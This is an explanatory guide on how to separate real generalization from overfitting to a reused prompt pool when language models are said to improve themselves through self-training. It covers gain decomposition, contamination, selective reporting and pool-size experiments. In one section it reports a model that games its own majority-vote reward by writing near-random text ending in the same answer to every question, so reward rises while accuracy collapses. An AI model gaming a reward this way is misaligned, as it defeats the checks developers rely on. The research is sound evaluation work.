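# How to tell real generalization from overfitting to a prompt set when a language model is said to improve itself

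## How self-training reuses prompts, and what a reported gain can consist of

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using text the model wrote. Developers give the model a set of prompts (questions, puzzles, instructions), have it write several answers to each, train it on the answers that look good, and repeat the process with the updated model. The method needs few or no human-written answers, which is most of its appeal now that expert-written training data is scarce and expensive. Papers usually report the outcome as self-improvement, meaning that the model scored higher on some test after the process than before it.

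*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. This definition allows outside help from teacher models, separate judges and programs that check answers, as long as the whole process runs by itself once started.

Self-training that runs for many rounds usually reuses the same prompts, and a model can get better at those prompts without getting much better at anything else. Part of a reported gain may therefore be limited to those prompts, and part may be limited to one benchmark (a published set of test problems with a scoring rule). Only the rest is improvement in the ability that people use the benchmark to measure.

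### One round, step by step

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran one of the earliest loops of this kind, and it is still the easiest to follow. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A round went like this:

1. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer for every question.
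2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and discards the reasoning that ended in a wrong one. On the questions it missed, the model gets a second try with the correct answer shown as a hint. If its reasoning now arrives at that answer, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
3. The researchers train the model on everything that survived.
4. The new model goes back to step 1, with the same 9,741 questions.

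One pass through generating, judging and training is a *round*, and the fixed set of questions is the *prompt pool*. Each round reuses the same questions, but an updated model writes new answers to them. Zelikman and colleagues restarted each round's training from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting (learning the particular training examples instead of what they have in common). Restarting resets the weights but doesn't change the questions, so the model from round ten is still the result of ten rounds of filtering against the same answer key.

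Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, where each round is a single small training step on a handful of prompts. The number of times each prompt is reused varies widely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 sampled answers to each. This amounted to 1.6 passes over the pool, so a typical question came up once or twice. By contrast, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pools as small as eight problems, repeating each one eight times to fill a batch of 64. After 100 steps, a model with an eight-problem pool has been trained on each problem 800 times.

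Some methods deliberately reuse prompts. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) keeps a buffer of prompts that the model currently gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, and fills up to three quarters of each batch from it. A prompt must wait ten steps before it can be reused, and it leaves the buffer after fifteen reuses. The buffer stores prompts without their old answers, so the model always learns from its current attempts. It holds prompts of medium difficulty because this kind of training learns from differences between the answers to one prompt, and there are no such differences when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

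### What judges the answers

Whatever decides which answers count as good is the *verifier*, and the main variants of self-training differ mostly in what they use for one.

STaR uses an answer key, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers applies the same idea in small steps. A program checks the final number of a maths problem, or runs code against test cases, and turns the result into a reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Over training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training against true solutions is called *oracle supervision*, and self-training loops without true solutions are usually compared against it.

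A model can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and grade each answer out of five, three times. They then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions, from 9.94% to 20.44%. Unusually, the loop reused few prompts, because a separate, fixed model wrote new ones for each round.

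In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used a fixed pool of logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers asked the model repeatedly whether each of its own solutions was correct, and kept only the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. Three rounds raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 31.0% to 44.1%. One round with the true solutions reached 46.6%.

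Majority voting requires even fewer resources. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each maths problem, took the most common one as the label, and rewarded every answer that matched it. (Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (2025), applies the same reward to the unlabelled test questions themselves.) *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the label can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be incorrect, or a small sample may happen to favour an answer that isn't the most likely. Sampling more answers reduces the second error but not the first. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes that consensus carries "no independent guarantee of correctness".

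Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own labels for a pool of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on held-out tests rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward shot up. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every question, so its answers always agreed with each other. At the default of 16 prompts per step, 600 steps cover 9,600 prompts. The decline therefore apparently began before the model had gone through the pool once, so prompt reuse can't be the whole explanation. When a model supplies its own labels, a rising reward is not evidence of rising accuracy, and measuring the gain on the pool requires grading the model's answers against the true ones.

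Finally, some loops write their own prompts. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes tasks and solves them, and an outside environment checks the solutions. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists several similar loops: R-Zero rewards a question-writer for maths problems on which the solver is uncertain, Agent0 adds tools and labels the answers by majority vote, and SPICE draws questions and reference answers from documents. Writing new prompts may not prevent overfitting, because the prompts all come from one question-writer and reflect its tendencies. The prompts may also get worse. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that in existing loops of this type, the quality of the self-written problems falls during training and learning levels off.

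Self-training can also reuse old prompts when the model writes new ones. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write short Lua programs and predict what each would print. The Lua interpreter supplied the correct output. Programs that the model got wrong at least once in four tries joined the training pool, which grew from 300 to 900 to 2,100 over three rounds. Each round trained on the whole pool, so the first 300 programs were used in all three.

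### Pass@1, validation sets and test sets

Language models answer with some randomness, so a single attempt at a problem is a poor measure of how well a model solves it. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Evaluators estimate it by sampling several answers per problem and averaging the fraction that are correct across problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 32 answers per problem, and Rahman and colleagues used 16.

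*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and it can barely change even when pass@1 rises sharply. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10%, but its pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. Training the model to solve the problem every time would raise pass@1 by 90 points and pass@32 by only about 3. Qi and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with pass@1 rising and pass@32 largely unchanged, which suggests that the loop raised the probability of answers the model could already produce (*sharpening*) and enabled it to solve few new problems.

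A *held-out set* is a set of prompts that developers keep out of training. They use a *validation set* to choose between versions of a model, for instance to decide when to stop training, and a *test set* only to measure the finished models. Yuan and colleagues kept the two separate. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, used 253 validation prompts to decide when to stop, and compared the finished models on 256 other prompts. A test set becomes a validation set once somebody uses its scores to pick a model.

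### Dividing a gain into three parts

Suppose an auditor can test a model before and after the loop on three kinds of prompts, always against true answers. G_pool is the gain on the pool's own prompts, G_fresh the gain on new prompts from the same source, and G_other the gain on tests of the same ability that come from somewhere else. Then

G_pool = (G_pool − G_fresh) + (G_fresh − G_other) + G_other

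This is only bookkeeping, since the added terms cancel, but each piece has a meaning. The first bracket is the *pool-specific* gain, which disappears as soon as the questions are new. The second is the *source-specific* gain, which carries over to new questions of the same make and no further. What remains is the *transferable* gain. An invented example:

| Prompts | Before | After | Gain in points |
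|---|---|---|---|
| The pool | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Fresh prompts, same source | 40% | 58% | 18 |
| Other tests of the same ability | 40% | 46% | 6 |

Of the 30 points gained here, 12 (30 − 18) are pool-specific, 12 (18 − 6) are source-specific, and 6 are transferable. Three research teams could each measure this model correctly and report gains of 30, 18 and 6 points.

Published figures rarely allow the full calculation, but the STaR results allow an estimate of the pool-specific part. Before its final training run, the loop solved 78.2% of the pool questions without the hint. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA questions outside the pool, where GPT-J had started at 36.6%. If GPT-J started out about equally good at both sets, which is likely since they belong to one dataset, the pool gain was about 42 points, of which about 6 were pool-specific. This estimate is rough because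 the 78.2% and 72.5% come from neighbouring rounds. Splitting the remaining 36 points would require the same model's scores on a different test of everyday reasoning.

Progress on the pool alone can rank models in the wrong order, because the model that improves faster on its pool may improve less on other problems. When Rahman and colleagues trained on eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its best training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 170. At those steps, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and Qwen had gained 32.1.

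This division works only if a point means the same thing on all three sets, and often it doesn't, because researchers often filter the pool by difficulty. Rahman and colleagues, for example, kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries. Suppose an auditor compares such a pool with unfiltered fresh prompts, half of which are so easy or so hard that no training would change the model's score on them. G_fresh will then be about half of G_pool, and subtracting it will show a large "pool-specific" gain even if the model learned nothing specific to the pool. To avoid this, the auditor needs to apply the same filter to the fresh prompts.

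Schröder's results have this problem at the next level down. Averaged over four repetitions of the experiment, accuracy rose from about 45% to 67% on held-out programs of the kind that the loop and a simple generator produced. On a separately built exam, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The first gain is about 14.5 points larger, but the exam was much harder at the outset, so some of that difference may not be source-specific.

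A high starting score distorts the result in a similar way, because it limits the possible gain. Gemma 3 4B already scored 89.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, before Qi and colleagues trained it on 20,000 general reasoning prompts. It could gain at most 10.8 points, and its score fell by 0.2. The same training added 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables. G_other therefore varies by benchmark, and anyone who reports only one of these results has chosen which value to show.

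The brackets can also come out negative. In their puzzle experiment, Qi and colleagues trained only on puzzles with two or three islanders and tested on up to eight:

| Islanders in the puzzle | Before | After three rounds | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 (as in training) | 62.0% | 75.2% | 13.2 | 35% |
| 4–5 | 31.0% | 49.6% | 18.6 | 27% |
| 6–8 | 10.3% | 19.7% | 9.4 | 10% |

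If the middle row stands in for "other tests", the source-specific part is 13.2 − 18.6 = −5.4 points, as though the model had learned the harder puzzles better than the ones it practised on. The easy puzzles had less room to improve, so the last column, calculated from the other figures, gives a more believable order, in which the benefit shrinks steadily as the puzzles move away from the training ones. A negative G_other also makes the source-specific part larger than the whole gain on fresh prompts. For example, gains of 30, 18 and −4 divide into 12, 22 and −4. Reporting the three gains with their starting scores is safer than turning the parts into percentages of a total.

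### When the only score is a benchmark score

Most papers report accuracy on a benchmark but not on the pool, so the reader has to work out which of the three gains the result resembles. STaR trained on CommonsenseQA's training questions and reported accuracy on its development questions, so its headline number is a G_fresh. A gain on a benchmark from a different source than the pool is closer to G_other. Overfitting to the pool can still raise the score on such a benchmark in three ways.

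The pool may overlap with the benchmark, because large collections of maths problems draw on the same competitions and websites as the tests do. A benchmark problem can appear in the pool word for word or lightly reworded, which is one form of *contamination*. Some developers check for both kinds of copy. For its latest Nemotron models, Nvidia screened training prompts for shared word sequences and for similar meaning (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

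Training on a pool of problems can raise scores on a test with a similar style, even if the two share no problems. One of Shafayat and colleagues' pools consists of 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and two of their three held-out tests are the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. No question repeats, so this is a fair test of whether the model learned more than the problems in its pool. But every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, and some topics and tricks recur in the competition, so some of the gain may be skill at AIME problems in particular. Even the answer format can matter. A model that lost marks because it put its answer where the grading program did not look will regain them all once training teaches it the format. Schröder found that most of the improvement an earlier version of the loop showed on its own test questions came from this kind of adaptation to how the questions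 were posed.

Part of a reported gain can come from using the benchmark to choose which model to report. A self-training loop produces a new model every round, usually under several settings, which gives researchers many results to choose from. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until its performance levelled off and reported the best results, which for CommonsenseQA meant the best score on the same development questions they used for evaluation. In the puzzle experiment, Qi and colleagues list third-round results of 44.1%, 42.5%, 40.4% and 42.6% at four settings of the threshold for accepting the model's own verdicts, and their headline figure is 44.1%. The four results average 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the second round, so the third round may have added almost nothing. Choosing this way does the most harm when the loop overfits, because the models then increasingly differ in ways unrelated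 to ability, and a lucky high score looks like progress.

Measurement error can look like a gain even when nobody has selected favourable results. *Light-R1* (2025), which describes a family of open maths models, reports that pass@1 differed by more than 3 points between repeated runs of the same model on the same test, with 16 or fewer answers per question. With 64 answers, the deviation fell to around 1 point. Many reported gains from a single round are no larger than 3 points.

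Error does not always average out, either. Schröder's original exam consisted of 889 programs chosen because the untrained model had failed on them, and under the final test conditions that model got 12 right. After one round of training, the four repetitions got between 92 and 131 right, which looks like a large gain. But almost any change to a model makes it succeed on some programs it used to fail and fail on others it used to get right, and on this exam the untrained model had very few successes to lose. Schröder then drew up a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to what the model could do. After the first round, accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the programs the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on the rest. The first group made up only 8.3% of the exam, so the overall change was 0.083 × (−37.1) + 0.917 × 3.8, or about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable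 from zero. The second and third rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points on the new exam.

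## Measure the effect of reusing the same prompts

The most direct way to measure how prompt reuse affects a model's gains is to train several copies of the model that differ only in how often they reuse prompts. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, some with as few as one prompt.

### How to run the experiment

The auditor fixes the number of training updates and the number of prompts in each update, and varies the number of distinct prompts in the pool. Then

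repeats per prompt = updates × prompts per update ÷ distinct prompts

For example, 500 updates of 128 prompts use 64,000 prompts in total. Each prompt is used once if the pool holds 64,000 prompts, ten times if it holds 6,400, and a thousand times if it holds 64. If every copy of the model instead made the same number of passes over its pool, the copy with the largest pool would also get the most training, and nobody could tell whether the larger pool or the extra training had helped.

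After every round, the auditor grades each copy against the true answers on its own pool and on fresh prompts from the same source. All copies get the same fresh prompts, with the same difficulty filter as the pool. This gives two curves per copy:

| Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on fresh prompts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally for every pool size | Reuse does no harm at these sizes |
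| Rises | Rises less with smaller pools | Some of the gain depends on variety in the prompts |
| Rises | Barely changes | The gain is pool-specific |
| Stays high | Rises, then falls | The model has begun to overfit, and the later rounds do harm |
| Has reached its ceiling | Keeps rising | Training still changes something that the pool can no longer measure |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | The training signal is too weak, perhaps because the prompts are too hard |

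The pool-specific gain is easy to confuse with the loss from reuse. Suppose a copy with 64 prompts gains 45 points on its pool and 15 on fresh prompts, while a copy with 64,000 prompts gains 20 on fresh prompts. The small-pool copy has a pool-specific gain of 30 points (45 − 15), but reuse has lowered its gain on fresh prompts by only 5 points (20 − 15). The 30 points matter a lot if a paper reports accuracy on the pool, but a gain measured on fresh prompts doesn't include them.

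### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in maths, on a pool of one problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, making 1,024 attempts per step. A program rewarded the attempts that matched the answer key.

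Training on the best single problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems raised that average to 35.9%, and a pool of 7,500 raised it to 36.7%. The larger pools were also reused heavily, since the runs lasted up to 2,000 steps, which is more than 200 passes over 1,209 problems and about 34 passes over 7,500. The experiment therefore has no condition in which the model sees each problem only once or twice.

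Accuracy on the training problem reached its ceiling before step 100, but the benchmark scores kept rising long afterwards. With one problem, the six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With another, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps on the first problem and 1,800 on the second, or well over a million attempts at each. Its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH-500 at step 1,860.

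A model can go on learning from a problem it has mastered because of how this method scores answers. It compares each answer with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero. If one is wrong, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each right answer gets about +0.4. A rare mistake therefore has a strong effect on training. Wang and colleagues also included a term in the training objective that encourages varied output, so the model keeps making occasional mistakes. Without this term, the benchmark scores improved little after step 150.

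Much of the gain had nothing to do with getting the training problem right. In a control run, Wang and colleagues rewarded every answer that the grading program could read, whether or not it was correct:

| Training on the same single problem | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Reward for a readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for a correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

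Format alone therefore accounted for 29.4 points of the 36.8-point gain on MATH-500 (80%) and 11.6 points of the 17.4-point average gain (67%). The same control on the pool of 1,209 problems reached 65.0% on MATH-500, so a large format effect is not limited to small pools.

"Format" here includes finishing the answer as well as putting it in the right place. A second language model judged the untrained model's work, accepting correct answers anywhere in the text, and scored it at 35.8%, close to the program's 36.0%. The program had therefore not missed many correct answers. But up to about 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 outputs trailed off into repetition, which can prevent the model from reaching a final answer, and a reward for readable answers teaches it to finish.

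Wang and colleagues ranked all 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during a 500-step run on the whole pool, and then tried several. They also reported results from the saved version of each model that did best on the test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the scores. But the choice of problem doesn't explain the main effect, since 12 of the 14 single problems they list raised MATH-500 scores by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem whose answer key was wrong (18 points) and one that was too hard for the model (9 points). About half of the 12 produced gains of no more than 31 points, which is close to the gain from the format reward.

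An auditor who runs this experiment should still draw several small pools at random, because the best single problem beat the worst of those 12 by 10 points.

The results also depend on the model. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks, with the same problem in the one-problem column throughout:

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of the full-pool gain from 1 problem |
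|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 49.1% | 59% |

The Llama row is weak evidence, because even the full pool gained only 2.3 points. The last row is more informative. This model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and training on one problem began to lower its scores after about 100 steps. With 4 or 16 problems it kept improving for longer, and 16 problems raised its score to 47.9%. For this model, at least, a larger pool seems to help partly by delaying the point at which training starts to lower scores.

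### When a tiny pool is enough

Baroian and Berger found a similar result while testing how long to wait before reusing a prompt. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, waiting only two steps did no visible harm, so they tried training on the same 32 prompts at every step. This matched or beat a baseline with about 13,000 prompts. Over 800 steps, the length of their baseline run, training uses each prompt about twice with the large pool and 800 times with the small one.

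Baroian and Berger did not conclude that reuse is safe, because earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models get better at maths even when the reward is random, so almost any training might have raised the score. They declared their tests on Qwen2.5 invalid and used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B for their main experiments. In these, their replay method made accuracy rise faster at first but level off sooner. In two of the three comparisons, the baseline ran for longer and levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect that their settings led to overfitting on a small number of prompts, but they ran each setting only once and would expect repeated runs to differ by about 2 points.

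*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when training on one prompt is enough. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on either a full pool of prompts or a single prompt, with separate runs for maths and logic. The logic tests included SynLogic, which has 35 types of artificial puzzle, and the "Operation" puzzles from KOR-Bench. The one-prompt column below is for the prompt they selected with Wang and colleagues' ranking method.

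| Model and test | Untrained | One prompt | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

One prompt gave most of the full gain in some rows and none in others. Wu and colleagues argue that one prompt works only where the model is already strong, meaning that the model often finds the right answer within several tries (a high pass@k). Pass@1 would not have predicted these results, because Qwen started at 27.2% on Operation, below Llama's 32.5% on MATH-500, yet one prompt helped Qwen a great deal and Llama not at all. Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the maths benchmark problems before, but this can't be the whole explanation, because one prompt also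 worked on the Operation puzzles, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of earlier exposure.

The SynLogic rows are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen initially failed the selected logic prompt every time, so it got no reward and had nothing to generalize. (The same prompt somehow raised Qwen's Operation score by 42 points. It's hard to see what the model could have learned from a puzzle it never solved, so the improvement probably has little to do with that puzzle's content.)

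Wu and colleagues dealt with this by training on two other puzzles, which each model could solve between one and five times in 16 tries. Both models soon mastered them. Their accuracy also rose on new puzzles of the same type but not on the other types in SynLogic, so the gain was source-specific. Without the separate curve for other types, an auditor would have seen accuracy rise on both the pool and fresh prompts, and might have concluded that logical reasoning had improved.

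### When the answers repeat as well

Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce given answers word for word. Reusing the prompts repeats those answers too, so one would expect it to overfit sooner than reinforcement learning.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the cleanest version of the pool-size experiment on this kind of training. It is ordinary supervised finetuning and not self-training, since other models had written the long worked solutions. They fixed the budget at 51,200 updates of one solution each and traded distinct solutions for repeats. Each smaller set was a subset of the next larger one. Every combination also had its own complete training run, because the learning rate changes on a schedule and a half-finished long run isn't equivalent to a finished short one. Average accuracy on the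 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out as follows:

| Passes × distinct solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

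Repetition helped all three models a great deal, up to a point. Olmo3-7B then levelled off, while the two Qwen models got worse, and the smaller one peaked earlier and declined further. The learning rate can't explain the gains from repetition, because Kopiczko and colleagues tuned it on the single-pass run and then used the same rate for every run.

The gains ended around when the models had memorized their training data. Olmo3-7B's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) was right 98% of the time on the training solutions after 16 passes and 100% of the time after 32. Meanwhile, its loss on 1,000 held-out solutions from the same collection kept rising. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the text that comes next, and rising loss on held-out data is the textbook sign of overfitting.

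These two results are compatible because validation loss penalizes a model for departing from someone else's wording, while the benchmarks check only the final answer. A model that has become confident in its own way of solving problems will have a higher validation loss but may score better on the benchmarks. Kopiczko and colleagues offer this as one interpretation and leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't use validation loss in place of accuracy on fresh prompts.

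As with Wang and colleagues' single problem, part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after single-pass training and about 89% after 32 passes. Completed answers became 3.7 times as common while accuracy rose by a factor of 2.3, so the higher completion rate could account for the entire gain. The correctness of the training solutions mattered surprisingly little. In a separate experiment with 16 passes, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and 37.3% after training on solutions that ended in a right answer.

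Repetition can also cause sudden overfitting. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of NanoGPT, a simple research language model, to predict ordinary text. Their version had an unusual addition, a set of tables that store a separate learned entry for each recent combination of two or three tokens. Training and validation loss fell together during the first pass, then diverged as soon as the text began to repeat. The gap widened in steps, mostly just after the start of each new pass. Without the tables, the gap stayed small even after 20 passes.

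To find out why, Yu and colleagues stopped training on the predictions that followed a random 2% of three-token contexts but kept training on everything else. In the model with tables, the gap then barely grew for those contexts (by 0.007 instead of 1.018 units of loss over one pass). The tables evidently let the model memorize what follows each context separately. In the model without tables, training on the other contexts still changed its predictions for the excluded ones. The probability this model gave to continuations it had seen in training rose from 0.22 to 0.39 for the excluded contexts, almost as high as the 0.41 for contexts that stayed in training.

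This is very different from self-training on prompts. Yu and colleagues also replayed maths problems with their reference answers as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, and found a gap there too. But the model wrote no answers and received no rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether real reinforcement learning would have the same effect. It is still a reason to test a model shortly after its pool starts to repeat, because an evaluation at the end of the first pass would have missed this problem.

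### What happens in later rounds

The experiments so far vary how much prompts are reused within one training run. In self-training, each round can also add to the effects of the previous one.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, followed Mistral-7B over several rounds on the training questions of GSM8K. The first round used the dataset's own solutions. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers per question, and the researchers checked them against the answer key. They compared three ways of using these answers:

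- Iterated finetuning trains the model on its correct answers.
- Iterated direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs, making a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one.
- A mixed method alternates between the two.

All three methods appeared to improve the model on GSM8K's own test questions. Accuracy was 61.8% after the first round, and the best later versions reached 68.9% with finetuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the mixed method. Across the models and datasets tested, gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five rounds.

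The researchers then tested the same models on the algebra problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems that are mostly harder than GSM8K's. Over the rounds, iterated DPO raised accuracy on these problems, while iterated finetuning and the mixed method lowered it, so G_other is negative for those two. One of those two had made the largest gain on GSM8K.

Wu and colleagues are sceptical of the DPO result as well. The algebra problems come in five levels of difficulty, and they measured the gap between the easiest and the hardest:

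disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) ÷ accuracy on level 1

Disparity grew over the rounds, and they conclude that DPO improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The rise in disparity can't establish this by itself, because disparity goes up whenever accuracy on level 1 improves by a larger proportion than accuracy on level 5. If level 1 rose from 40% to 50% and level 5 from 10% to 11%, disparity would rise from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model improved on both. An auditor should look at accuracy at each level.

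Prompt reuse may not have caused the losses on algebra, either. All the rounds used the same questions, so there is no round with different questions to compare them with. Each round also continued training the previous round's model, which could explain the losses too. STaR restarted from the original model every round.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, provide some evidence that this choice matters. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They studied traits instead of accuracy. They gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, trained each generation on text from the one before, and had another model score the trait's strength out of 100.

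When each round trained the original model to imitate text from the previous round's model, the trait mostly persisted or faded. When the training data were free-form documents, it grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. In contrast, iterated DPO that continued from the latest model made traits grow under a wide range of settings. Most of this growth disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted DPO from the original model each round.

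Their DPO loop always labeled the newest model's answers as preferred over the original model's, regardless of quality, so it pushed in the same direction every round. A loop that checks answers against a key has no such push, and its accuracy may well behave differently. Still, changes can build up when weights carry over, and an auditor who sees a decline in later rounds needs to separate the effect of this build-up from the effect of reuse. One way is to run two loops that continue from the latest model, one with the same prompt pool every round and one with new prompts from the same source. If only the first declines on fresh prompts, reuse is the likely cause. If both decline, the cause is probably the method or the build-up of changes.

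### Why a model can memorize its pool and still improve elsewhere

A language model that has already learned a great deal can memorize its training prompts and still improve on others, although in ordinary machine learning memorization is a warning that the model has learned little else. Memorizing one problem, or a few hundred solutions, uses little of the capacity of a model with billions of parameters. The same updates also strengthen habits that are useful on nearly every problem, such as writing out the steps, stopping, and giving the answer in a readable form. Yu and colleagues' results show this kind of sharing on a small scale, since the model without tables improved on the contexts excluded from training because it improved on the rest. Once accuracy on the pool has reached its ceiling, further improvement in these habits is visible only on other prompts.

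Success with a tiny pool is also evidence of where the ability came from. The problem that Wang and colleagues used most is an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. It contains no number theory, but after training on it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the number theory problems in MATH-500 rose from 24.2% to 79.0%. The model can't have learned number theory from this problem, so it must have already been able to solve many of the test problems, or have encountered them before, and the training made it solve them more reliably.

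Wang and colleagues also tested this without training. They put the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself before each test question. This alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, a gain 87% as large as the one from training on the problem, which raised it to 79.2%. The worked example was less effective for the 1.5B model, where it added 23.0 points compared with 36.8 from training.

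Drawing out an existing ability is still useful, for instance when it gets a model to finish its answers. But a claim of self-improvement usually implies that more rounds will bring more ability, and these gains stop once the model reliably does what it already could. Some of the gain may also be new ability. Rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score by 7.4 points more than rewarding readable ones, and neither experiment shows whether that difference was learned or drawn out.

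The best sign of teaching in these experiments is a large pool succeeding where a small one fails. On SynLogic, training on the full pool raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on single puzzles did not improve its performance on other puzzle types. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a varied pool is more likely to contain some puzzles the model can already solve, which gives it a reward to start from. An auditor could check this by also training on a small pool that covers several puzzle types but contains only puzzles the model sometimes solves. If that pool also fell far short of the full one, variety itself would be the more likely reason.

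## Choose what to hold out

The pool-size experiment depends on fresh prompts, and "fresh" can mean several things. On SynLogic, for example, training on single puzzles looked like a success or a failure depending on which puzzles were held out. The main choices, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Held-out set | What a gain on it rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
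| Random split of the pool | Memorized questions | Familiar templates, topics, wording or answer format |
| Unseen templates or topics, same source | Memorized recipes for particular templates | The source's style and answer format |
| Harder problems of the same kind | A method that works only at the trained difficulty | More reliable use of a method that fits only this kind of problem |
| Another benchmark for the same ability | Habits that suit only one source | A shared format, or contamination |
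| Another task format | Dependence on how the question is posed | Contamination |
| Problems written after the data cutoff, or generated afresh | Earlier exposure to the test problems | Anything the new problems have in common with the pool |

The last row concerns the age of the problems and not their content, so it can be combined with any of the others.

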